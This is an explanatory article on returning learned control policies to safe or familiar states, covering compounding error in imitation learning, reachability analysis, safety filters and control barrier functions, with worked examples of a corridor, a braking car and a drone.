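# Returning learned agents to familiar and safe states: reachability, barrier functions, recovery policies, and language-model agents

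## What does it mean for a learned policy to be recoverable?

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. In modern robots and driving software, this rule is usually a neural network trained on examples, such as recordings of a human operator. The policy responds to the state, which is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what can happen next. A car's state includes its speed, the wetness of the road and the other traffic. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is its input text. The training examples cover some states densely and others thinly or not at all. Engineers call this spread the training distribution, and they call a state unlike the examples out-of-distribution (OOD).

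Learned policies tend to work well inside their training distribution and unpredictably outside it. A perturbation is any event that moves the agent off its normal course, such as a shove, a gust, a worn tyre or the agent's own mistake. Control engineers studied which states a system can recover from long before neural networks drove cars. For a learned policy, recovery can mean returning to safe states or to states familiar from its training, and a way back may exist that the policy would never take.

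### Compounding error

A policy's own mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar states, even without an outside disturbance. In behaviour cloning, the simplest way of learning from examples, a network learns to predict the action an expert took in each recorded state. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few states that follow one. The network occasionally does make a mistake, which leads to a slightly unfamiliar state. Another mistake is more likely there, and it takes the policy further from the recorded states.

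*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gave this analysis its standard form, building on an earlier theorem by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the clone picks a wrong action with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, and that each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Over a task of T steps, the clone's expected cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because each of the T steps carries a chance of about ε of a first mistake, and in the worst case that mistake adds a cost of 1 to every remaining step, of which there are up to T. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the excess would be at most Tε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

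Mistakes can actually grow with the square of the number of steps, so the quadratic growth is not just a result of loose bounds. Ross and colleagues quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a predictor that learned with the correct previous output as its input and must then run on its own outputs. With the same numbers, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and about 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the mistakes.

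A second bound in the same paper depends on recoverability. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is measured on the states that the clone itself reaches, the excess cost is at most uTε. When the expert could recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. But u can be as large as T if one mistake ruins the rest of the task, which makes the bound quadratic in T again.

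Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that linear growth is possible from recordings alone under three conditions. Training must use the logarithmic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the expert's action. The expert must be deterministic and follow the same rule at every step, and the network must be able in principle to represent that rule exactly. For experts who randomise, the quadratic growth remains unless something like recoverability holds.

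Cloning is harder for robots because their actions are continuous. A clone can never match a joint torque exactly, so results that count exact matches do not apply. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a smooth, deterministic clone of a smooth, deterministic expert can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that damps out disturbances by itself. Their proof uses two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's policy would destabilise the other system, so a clone that imitates well must destabilise one of them. In their simulation, random inputs or no inputs ended with smaller errors than any learned policy. The errors were larger at first but did not build up. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning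 Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a worst-case factor of 2^H over H steps, or about a million after 20 steps.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain cloning limits the error when the expert's policy stabilises the system and the demonstrations are spread widely enough to include states near the expert's path as well as those on it.

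### Four sets of states

A corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, can illustrate how these ideas differ. Cell 0 is a pit, and the floor of cell 1 slopes so that an agent there slides into the pit whatever it does. A one-way door leads from cell 7 to cell 8. The training data cover cells 3 to 6, where the policy has learned to step right from 3 and 4 and left from 5 and 6, so an undisturbed agent ends up moving back and forth between 4 and 5. Outside those cells, the policy's behaviour depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. It steps left from 2 and 7.

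| Set | Cells | Why the boundary lies there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 3 to 6 | The demonstrations went no further |
| Policy's own recovery set | 3 to 7 | From 7 the policy steps back to 6; from 2 it steps onto the slope |
| Recoverable set | 2 to 7 | A step right from 2 would reach 3; no route leads back through the door |
| Safe set | 2 to 9 | An agent in 8 or 9 can pace about for ever; from 1 no action helps |

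An agent pushed from cell 4 to cell 2 could recover by stepping right to cell 3, but this policy steps left and the agent is lost. A push from cell 6 to cell 8 leaves the agent safe but stranded. A push from cell 6 to cell 7 does no harm, but only by luck, because cell 7 is as unfamiliar as cell 2.

Nothing bad has happened yet in cell 1. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, call this "delayed danger" and give the example of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen. They use the term "safe islands" for regions like cells 8 and 9, which an agent can enter but has no safe way to leave. They worry that an agent may get stuck in one and do its job badly from then on.

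Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, set three separate conditions on any state an exploring agent may visit: the state must be safe, the agent must be able to reach it through safe states, and it must be able to return from it through safe states. Cell 8 is safe and can be reached safely, but the agent can't return from it safely. If the door led from 8 to 7 instead, the agent could return safely from cells 8 and 9 but could reach them only if pushed.

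Control theory has older names for much of this. In the vocabulary of *The method of characteristics revisited*, the states from which a system can stay inside a region for ever form the region's viability kernel, and the states from which it can reach a target before leaving the region form the target's viable-capture basin. With the pit excluded from the region and the training data as the target, these are the safe set and the recoverable set. (Anyone can work them out for ten cells. For an aircraft, computing the safe set is a field in its own right.)

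Chance complicates the definitions a little. If a step right from cell 2 works only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent in place, the agent still gets out, after two tries on average. If the step has even a small chance of sending the agent down the slope, returning is risky. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) counts a state as returnable when some action has a chance of making progress towards the safe set and no chance of leaving the permitted region, which includes the first case but not the second. The return may take arbitrarily long, but its expected length is finite.

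*Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) comes closest to the corridor's scheme. It defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy stays safe forever, and its recoverable set as the states outside the feasible set from which some other actions lead safely back in. Unlike the corridor's scheme, it aims to return the car to states where its policy is *competent*, whether or not the training data covered them. In the corridor, the feasible set would be cells 3 to 9, because no action in 8 or 9 does harm, and the recoverable set would be cell 2 alone.

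The test road has an on-ramp. The policy steers the car towards the centre line only when the car is already near the centre of the main road, and elsewhere steers it further away. From some positions on the ramp, a better policy could keep the car safe indefinitely, but no manoeuvre could return it to where the original policy is safe. These positions are like cells 8 and 9, with a second pit at the far end and a policy that walks towards it.

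Guan and Li also replayed a junction from real driving logs. A network's estimate of whether the policy would stay safe fell below its cut-off at 9.0 seconds, and the car crashed at 14.1 seconds. Nothing had gone visibly wrong in between. When a modified policy took over at 9.0 seconds, the car sped up and got through the junction.

The gap between the states a policy does return from and those that some policy could return from can be wide. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to this gap for robot arms in simulation. It collected moments at which a policy had gone astray, and counted a moment as recoverable if other policies could finish the task from there. On one of its two platforms, RoboTwin, policies completed the task from 15 to 20% of their own deviations, while the best alternative policy did so from 58 to 70% of the same ones. Selection widens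 that gap, because the moments came from runs in which the original policy had already failed. Success from ordinary starting positions is also a poor guide to the size of a policy's own recovery set. On the second platform, LIBERO, a policy called UnifoLM succeeded in 98.83% of runs from ordinary starts and 48% from the recovery positions, while π0.5, which was slightly worse from ordinary starts, reached 64.4% from the recovery positions, a result that selection does not explain.

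The recoverable set also depends on what the agent can do. If the corridor agent has a key to the door, cells 8 and 9 become recoverable, though the cells themselves have not changed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found the same with a simulated robot arm. They restarted each of 66 failed runs from many saved moments, and counted a moment as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from it was at least one half. When the policy carried on alone, 14 of the runs contained a recoverable moment. When the arm could also run a fixed routine (pause, let go, back off, hand control back to the policy), 34 did. With a deliberately weakened policy, however, adding the routine reduced the count from 50 of 51 runs to 43.

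### Three kinds of perturbation

A shove changes the state by moving the agent to another cell. The corridor stays the same, so we only need to determine which set the new cell belongs to.

A change in the dynamics leaves the agent where it is but changes the sets around it. If the slope extends up the corridor to include cells 2 and 3, the safe set shrinks to cells 4 to 9, and cell 3 becomes deadly even though it is still familiar to the policy. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures a milder case, in which a moving cart has to balance a pendulum upright, using about 81,000 starting states. A policy trained on a simplified model of the pendulum stabilised it from about 33% of those states on the same model, but from only about 20% on a more faithful model of the laboratory apparatus. A policy trained on the faithful model stabilised it from 57% there, so the 20%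 reflects the mismatch between models more than any limit of the hardware.

A misleading observation can cause a wrong action even though it moves neither the agent nor the sets. If the agent is in cell 3 but its sensor reports cell 6 for one step, the policy takes the right action for cell 6 and steps left, into cell 2. The sensor then correctly reports cell 2, and the policy steps left again, onto the slope. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not have caught the false reading, because readings of cell 6 are familiar.

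The physical state does not fully describe the situation of a policy that observes the world only through its sensors. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues encountered this problem in the sensor-noise variants of their tasks. To restart a run fairly, they had to reproduce the sensor corruption from the original run as well as the position of every joint. When a test revealed a mismatch in the observations, they had to redo the affected restarts.

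### Familiar states in which a policy still errs

Familiarity can be estimated from data, but a familiar state is not necessarily safe. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) use the common definition, under which a state and action together count as in-distribution if their probability density in the training data is above a chosen threshold. They add that meeting the threshold does not guarantee that a learned policy is accurate there. Density also measures only how often a state and action appeared in the data, not whether they are harmful.

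Checking that the next action is familiar does not ensure that an agent can stay within its training data. Kang and colleagues give the example of an agent with two available actions, both common enough in the data to pass a familiarity threshold. One of them leads to states where every available action is rare. An agent that checks only its next step may take that action, and after that it cannot avoid leaving the data.

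*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that covering the right states is not enough if the demonstrations contain errors or mix the styles of several operators. Mixed styles can cause failures even when every demonstration is good. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that learns the average drives into the obstacle.

Suppose one in fifty of the recorded actions at cell 3 of the corridor is wrongly recorded as "left". A policy that copies the data faithfully will step left from cell 3 one time in fifty, and from cell 2 it never comes back. After fifty visits to cell 3, the chance that it has gone into the pit is about 64%. Testing the policy on held-out recordings with the same flaw would not reveal the problem, because the policy matches them perfectly. The survey recommends also running the policy through whole tasks and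 checking whether it keeps making progress.

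## From which states can failure still be avoided?

For a car or an aircraft, whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers compute the safe set with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, named after the partial differential equation it solves. The method scores each state by how close the agent must come to failure from there, even if it acts as well as possible.

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b its braking rate, which gives 400/10 = 40 m. It can still stop in time from 45 m away, but from 35 m braking can no longer prevent a collision, even though the car has not hit anything yet.

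### Margins and values

The calculation starts from a margin function g(s), usually the signed distance to the failure set, which is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. At 35 m the car's margin is +35, because the margin ignores speed. The value function looks ahead:

V(s) = max over policies of (min over time of g)

Each policy has a worst moment, when the margin is smallest. V(s) is the margin at that moment under the policy that keeps it largest. For the car, that policy is to brake fully at once, which gives V = d − v²/2b at a distance d from the obstacle. V is +5 at 45 m and −5 at 35 m. The safe set contains all the states where V ≥ 0, so a car that stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle counts as safe. (Some papers flip the signs or count zero as failure.)

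Trying every policy is impossible for most systems, but the value of a state depends in a simple way on the value of the next one. If s′ is the state that action a leads to, then

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one still to come. This is a Bellman equation, the kind of step-by-step relation that most of reinforcement learning uses. To solve it, a computer sets V equal to g everywhere, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side to every state until V stops changing. The table shows the car's margins if it brakes from 45 m. A negative margin is how far the car would overrun the front of the obstacle.

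| Seconds of full braking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, 5 m/s²: distance left (m) | 45 | 27.5 | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Wet road, 4 m/s²: distance left (m) | 45 | 27 | 13 | 3 | −3 | −5 |

On the dry road, the first pass extends one second ahead and lowers the starting state's value from 45 to 27.5. Later passes lower it to 15, 7.5 and finally 5, where it stays.

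On the wet road, the car needs 400/8 = 50 m to stop. The true value at 45 m is now −5, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s whatever the driver does. A value function computed for the dry road still gives +5 because its only inputs are distance and speed, which haven't changed.

Computing a safe set takes so long that engineers often do it in advance, assuming they know the dynamics perfectly. Shih, Meier and Rai warn in *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* that such a set becomes inaccurate when this assumption is wrong. They instead start with a cautious safe set and revise it as the robot learns about its actual dynamics.

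### Disturbances as an opponent

The calculation can also allow for uncertainty from the start. In the standard formulation, which Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, set out, everything the agent does not control becomes a second player who is trying to cause a failure. The Bellman equation gains one term:

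V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of (min over d of V(s′)) }

Here d is the opponent's move, such as a gust of wind or a loss of grip. The opponent can respond to what the agent is doing at that moment but cannot foresee what it will do later. Its strength has a limit, which the engineer must choose. (With no limit, almost no state would be safe.)

If the engineer assumes that the braking rate can lie anywhere between 4 and 5 m/s², the opponent always picks 4, the car needs 50 m to stop, and the calculation correctly rejects the state at 45 m. If the engineer assumes a range of 4.5 to 5, the car needs only 44.4 m. The calculation then certifies 45 m with about half a metre to spare, but the car still crashes on the wet road because the guarantee covers only disturbances within the assumed range.

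A wider limit reduces performance, because the car must keep 50 m clear on dry days too. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), describes an alternative for systems with random disturbances, which replaces the margin with an indicator that is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. The value of a state then becomes the lowest achievable probability of ever failing from there.

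### Coming back to a target

So far the agent has only had to stay out of the failure set. Finding the recoverable set is a reach-avoid problem, which means finding the states from which an agent can reach a target set, here the training data, without entering the failure set on the way.

The calculation needs a second margin, ℓ(s), which is positive inside the target and negative outside it. With the signs used here, the Bellman equation that Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, give is

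V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′) } }

A state gets a positive value if it is outside the failure set and is either in the target or one step from a state with a positive value. In the corridor, with cells 3 to 6 as the target, the calculation starts by marking those four cells. The next pass adds cells 2 and 7, and the pass after that adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

Hsu and colleagues point out that if we compute the safe set and the set of states that can reach the target separately, their overlap can include states that cannot reach the target safely. For example, if an island's only bridge to the mainland runs through the failure set, someone on the island can stay safe forever or reach the mainland, but cannot do both.

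The overlap can also leave out states that belong in the reach-avoid set, because an agent may reach the target first and fail afterwards. If the corridor's slope extends to cell 3, the reach-avoid calculation still counts an agent there as successful, even though it then slides into the pit. Returning to familiar states is therefore only useful if the agent can stay safe once it gets there. Engineers can shrink the target to states where the agent can stay safe, or switch to another controller on arrival.

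### From grids to neural networks

The classical method stores V in a table with one entry for each point on a grid. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) used a grid with 81 points per variable for a collision-avoidance game between two aircraft. The game has three variables, so the grid has about 531,000 points. Each additional variable multiplies that number by 81, so a quadrotor described by 13 variables would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points at the same resolution.

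Ganai and colleagues put the practical limit at six dimensions. A system's structure sometimes allows the problem to be solved with fewer variables. For example, the positions and headings of two aircraft make six variables, but whether they collide depends only on their relative position and heading, which make three. Givens and colleagues could therefore get the exact answer from the three-variable game.

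Reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates V for a given state. After each step of experience, training moves the estimate for s towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, computed with the network's estimate for s′. This method needs no grid or equations of motion.

The plain safety equation is unsuitable for this procedure because it has false solutions. Akametalu and colleagues note that any constant lower than every margin satisfies it. For example, if every margin g(s) is above −1,000 and the estimate is −1,000 for every state, then min{g(s), −1,000} is also −1,000, so training leaves the estimate unchanged. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from V = g, but a network's first estimate depends on its initial weights.

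Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets it as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. Applying the equation to any two sets of estimates shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times its previous size. This property, called contraction, means that the equation has exactly one solution and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact solutions for small problems, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

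With the discount, V ≥ 0 no longer guarantees that failure can be avoided. The present margin contributes directly to the score, so a doomed state can score well if it is still far from failure. On the wet road, with one update per second and γ = 0.9, the discounted value at 45 m is +5.1, although the true value is −5. With γ = 0.99 it is −3.9, which has the right sign. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true value, but the contraction weakens. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the way this discount enters the equation "ad hoc".

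For the reach-avoid problem, discounting gives a cautious estimate of the safe set. Hsu and colleagues count an episode that ends early outside the target as a failure, which lowers the values of states from which the agent has yet to reach the target. They proved that the resulting set always lies inside the true reach-avoid set and normally grows to fill it as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

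Later formulations keep the boundary exactly at zero. In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ. Because γᵗ is positive, this doesn't change the margin's sign, so the doomed car's score stays negative (−2.95 with γ = 0.9). *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) also keeps the boundary at zero, using an equation that reinforcement learning can solve from samples.

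All of these results describe exact solutions, which a trained network only approximates, so its learned values can be too optimistic even with a discount that provably errs towards caution. Hsu and colleagues measured how often their networks predicted a safe arrival that the learned policy then failed to achieve. This false-success rate was 6.6% and 7.9% for two versions of a simple car, 20% for a lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars.

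Running the learned policy forward in a simulator before trusting a state could remove the false successes for the simple cars. This check is only as accurate as the simulator. It also finds only the states from which the learned policy succeeds, the counterpart of a policy's own recovery set.

### The least-restrictive safety filter

A value function can be used to supervise a policy trained for a different purpose. A least-restrictive safety filter lets the policy's action through if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a safe action. The filter is called least restrictive because it leaves all other actions unchanged.

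Suppose the car's policy is always to maintain speed, and the filter checks it once a second. At 65 m on the dry road, another second at 20 m/s would bring the car to 45 m, where V is +5, so the filter allows it. At 45 m, another second would bring the car to 25 m, where V is −15, so the filter brakes instead, and the car stops 5 m short.

If the road is wet and the filter still uses the dry-road values, it can brake too late. At 65 m the car is still safe because it needs only 50 m to stop, but the filter allows another second at full speed. At 45 m the car can no longer stop in time, even though the filter then brakes as hard as it can.

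The filter in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019) also takes over when new observations reduce confidence in the model that the safety guarantee relies on. In an experiment, a quadrotor learned to fly under this filter without crashing, although the safety analysis treated it as a point mass. It also retreated safely from a strong disturbance the experimenters introduced mid-flight. Later filters replace the equations of motion with a learned world model, and some researchers have applied a reachability filter to language-model agents.

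A filter can work with a safe set smaller than the largest possible one, and with safe actions that are not the best possible. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed backup policy and requires two properties of a certified set. The set must contain no failure states, and the backup policy must lead from every state in the set to another state in it. An agent that starts in the set then never leaves it, because each of its actions has either passed the filter's check or come from the backup policy. Proving that a set defined by a neural network has these properties is much harder than training the network.

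### Verifying and correcting learned values

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on a network's error over a whole region of states. The method alternates between training the network and running a solver that searches for a state where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen amount. If the solver finds one, training continues near that state. If it proves that none exists, the true value is within a known distance of the network's value everywhere in the region.

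The test system had only two variables, position and velocity, like the braking car, and the network had 16 neurons. The solver certified an error of at most 0.30 in 1,367 seconds. It found a counterexample to a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, and more training fixed that. The smallest bound it proved was 0.243, which took 5,537 seconds, about an hour and a half. A cautious user could then treat a state as safe only if its learned value is at least 0.243.

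Clement and colleagues certified networks for systems with up to six variables. Earlier work trained on individual counterexamples, whereas their method maps whole regions where the certificate is wrong and trains on samples from them before calling an exact verifier. For a simulated robot arm, the certified set covered 69.9% of the states from which the backup policy was safe, up from 49.0% with the earlier method. For a pole balanced on a cart, the new method was faster but covered no more (45.0% against 45.9%). Low coverage makes a filter intervene in states where it doesn't need to, but it doesn't make the filter dangerous.

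They also tested a filter on a simulated model racing car with five random arrangements of obstacles. The unfiltered controller crashed in all five runs, and the backup policy on its own crashed in four. The filtered car finished every run without a collision, but the filter was in control 58% of the time on average. The filtered car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set, so the test does not isolate the effect of the certificate. The proof covers a network's approximation of the car's dynamics, so it would apply exactly to the simulated car only if that approximation were perfect.

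For larger systems, researchers usually settle for a statistical guarantee. Smith and colleagues simulated a race between two drones, with 12 state variables. From 158 random pairs of nearby starting states, they estimated how far small differences in position and velocity could grow, and certified only states that left enough room for that growth. With 99.9% confidence, the chance of wrongly certifying a state drawn the same way as the samples is at most 10%. Lowering this bound to 1% would take about 1,580 pairs. The guarantee does not cover the states that the drone meets during a race, since these follow a different distribution.

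When the drone is outside every certified region, their controller switches from the learned policy to a planner that steers towards the nearest one. Across 500 starting positions, the combined system won safely more often than any alternative they tried, including the learned policy alone. In a timing test, the planner ran in 38% of the control steps and took 158 milliseconds per step on their workstation, which is too slow for a drone that must choose an action every 100 milliseconds.

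Givens and colleagues changed the training itself so that errors tend to be underestimates, which are safer than overestimates. They compared their method, ConDR, with DeepReach, a 2021 method that trains a network to satisfy the continuous-time equation at random points. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, and in the two aircraft games its value was too high in 34% and 53% of states. With ConDR, the figures were about 4% and 1%. An overestimate makes a filter treat an unsafe state as safe only when it turns a negative value into a positive one, which is much rarer. DeepReach classified 0.2% and 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR less than 0.1% in both games.

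ConDR pushes the error in the equation to the pessimistic side by a chosen safety margin. Pessimism alone is useless because a network can achieve it by classifying every state as unsafe. This happened when Givens and colleagues removed the parts of the training that prevent it. The filter then overrode the pilot constantly, and the aircraft collided in 34.8% of runs, about twice as often as with no filter.

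| Task | State variables | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, simple pursuer, safe starts | 3 | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| Two aircraft, learned pursuer, safe starts | 6 | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |
| Three cars, unverified starts | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadrotor, unverified starts | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision. In the first two rows, every run began in a state known to be safe, so a filter with the exact value function should have had no collisions. The 7.8% in the second row therefore reflects the error that remained in the learned values. In the last two rows, some runs may have started in states from which a collision was already unavoidable. ConDR's filter intervened about as often as DeepReach's, except on the quadrotor, where it took over in 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for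 DeepReach's.

The safety margin also gives some protection when the model is wrong. Givens and colleagues made the pursuing aircraft faster and the fleeing one slower than in the filter's model. For filters trained with margins of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, the collision rate stayed roughly steady until the change in speed reached about 2%, 5% and 10% respectively, and then rose. Larger margins made the estimated boundary less accurate, because the filter classed more safe states as unsafe.

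The braking car shows that such a margin can be hard to choose. At 20 m/s, the wet road adds 10 m to the stopping distance, so a filter that requires a dry-road value of at least 10 would reject the state at 45 m. At 30 m/s, the wet road increases the stopping distance from 90 m to 112.5 m, and the same filter would certify a car 100 m from the obstacle even though the car can no longer stop in time.

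## Can a barrier function bring a system back as well as hold it in?

Reachability analysis scores each state by considering everything that could follow from it. A control barrier function (CBF) avoids most of that work by limiting how fast a system may approach the edge of a safe region. The limit gets stricter as the system nears the edge, and the controller enforces it by checking an inequality at the current state.

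An engineer describes the region with a function h(x), which is positive inside, zero on the edge and negative outside. The barrier condition limits how fast h may fall:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ, the rate of change of h, depends on the state x and the control u. The function α can be any increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = 2h. If every state has a permitted control that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

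On the edge, h is zero and the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, so the system cannot cross. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this edge condition to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s. Some earlier barrier methods also applied ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere inside the region, so the system could never move towards the edge. The modern condition lets the system approach the edge, but more slowly the closer it gets.

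The condition can supervise any policy. If the policy intends the control u₀, the filter solves

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

This is a quadratic program, which a computer can usually solve in milliseconds. The filter leaves u₀ unchanged if it already satisfies the condition and otherwise replaces it with the nearest control that does.

Suppose x is a drone's height in metres above a minimum altitude, and the controller sets its vertical speed directly, so ẋ = u. With h = x and α(h) = 2h, the condition is u ≥ −2x. If the policy commands a 3 m/s descent at x = 1, the filter changes u = −3 to u = −2. At x = 0.1 the descent limit is 0.2 m/s, and at x = 0 the drone may not descend.

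Real vehicles have inertia, which makes h harder to choose. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) gives a valid choice for problems like the braking car, h = d − v²/2b, which is the car's value function from the reachability analysis. The distance d to the obstacle would not work by itself because it ignores speed. With α(h) = h, a car travelling at 20 m/s on the dry road must brake at (20 − h)/4 m/s² or more.

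| Distance at 20 m/s (m) | 65 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (m) | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Least braking required (m/s²) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 | 6.25 |

The barrier filter starts braking gently at 60 m, while the least-restrictive filter waits until the last moment and then brakes fully. With α(h) = 2h, the barrier filter would start at 50 m and brake harder afterwards.

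### Attraction from outside

If a gust pushes the drone down to x = −1, h is negative and the right-hand side of the condition becomes positive. The filter then requires u ≥ 2, so the drone must climb. If it climbs no faster than required, its height is x(t) = −e^(−2t), which keeps approaching the minimum altitude but never reaches it. The drone is 13.5 cm below the minimum after one second and 1.8 cm below after two.

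In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016) proved that this attraction is general. They define a function that is zero inside the region and equal to −h outside. The barrier condition forces this function to fall wherever it is positive, which makes it a Lyapunov function, the standard tool for proving that a system converges to a target. The proof needs the condition to hold on an open set that extends beyond the region's edge. A barrier function that satisfies the condition only inside the region can hold a system in, but doesn't guarantee that the system will return if it is pushed out.

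Attraction also limits the harm from a disturbance that the model leaves out. In a steady downdraught of 1 m/s, the drone moves at ẋ = u − 1, while the filter still enforces u ≥ −2x. A policy that keeps trying to descend will bring the drone to rest at x = −0.5, where the required climb cancels the downdraught. Xu and colleagues proved that under a small enough lasting disturbance, the system converges to a slightly larger region, whose size depends on the strength of the disturbance.

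This assumes that the drone can climb as fast as the condition requires. If its top climbing speed is 1 m/s, the quadratic program has no solution at x = −1, because the condition requires at least 2 m/s there. Yet climbing at full speed would bring the drone back in one second. A gentler α, such as α(h) = h, lowers the required speed at x = −1 to 1 m/s, but further down it also requires more than 1 m/s.

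The program also has no solution for the car at 35 m, since the condition requires braking at 6.25 m/s² and the brakes can supply only 5. But this car really will crash. We therefore can't tell from the lack of a solution whether the system can still recover, and a controller that relies on the program needs a separate rule for what to do when there is no solution.

No choice of h could have saved the car. Its h describes the largest possible safe set, so any state from which the car could return to that set without a collision would already be in it. A barrier function can bring a system back only if its region is smaller than the full safe set, or if leaving the region is not itself a disaster. A minimum altitude well above the ground meets this requirement, as does a lane marking with a hard shoulder beyond it.

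### Backup barrier functions

For most machines, nobody can write down a formula like the car's. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) warns that methods for explicitly finding such regions scale badly and may greatly underestimate the largest one. A backup barrier function avoids the need for a formula by using a fixed fallback controller, such as full braking, and a small set where the system can obviously remain, such as all states in which the car is standing still.

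At each moment, the computer simulates the path the system would take if the fallback took over now. The current state counts as safe if that path avoids failure and reaches the small set within a fixed time T. Chen and colleagues define h(x) as the smallest margin along the path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the small set. For the car with full braking, this again gives d − v²/2b.

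This construction guarantees that the filter's program has a solution whenever h ≥ 0, even with weak actuators. The fallback controller's action is then always a solution, because it moves the system along the path that the computer has already simulated, so none of the margins ahead gets worse.

This approach can be overly cautious. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) notes that the size of the certified set depends on the choice of fallback. A fallback that brakes at only 2.5 m/s² needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the set would exclude a car at that speed with 45 m to stop, even though full braking could save it. In a lane-keeping test, Chen and colleagues found that their first fallback gave a smaller set than Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, but a more aggressive fallback gave almost the same set as that analysis.

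They also compared computing times. For a car model with three state variables, the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation was done in advance and took 37.3 seconds. The backup method needed no advance calculation but took about 5 milliseconds per decision. For a quadrotor with 16 variables, the backup method took about 33 milliseconds per decision, and the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation was infeasible.

A short simulation horizon can also make the set too small. Full braking stops the car from 20 m/s in 4 seconds, so a 3-second simulation would reject that speed even on an empty road. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, Uzun and Daş (2026) have the system store small regions along fallback paths that it has already certified. A later simulation only has to reach one of these regions, from which the same fallback is known to succeed. Their simulated quadrotor completed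 its task safely with a shorter horizon than the standard method used.

The simulated path is a prediction, so a disturbance can make it wrong. Chen and colleagues say that their method handles hostile disturbances poorly, and in their test with two aircraft they assumed that the other aircraft kept a fixed heading. *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2024) adds a bound on how far a disturbance could push the system from the predicted path.

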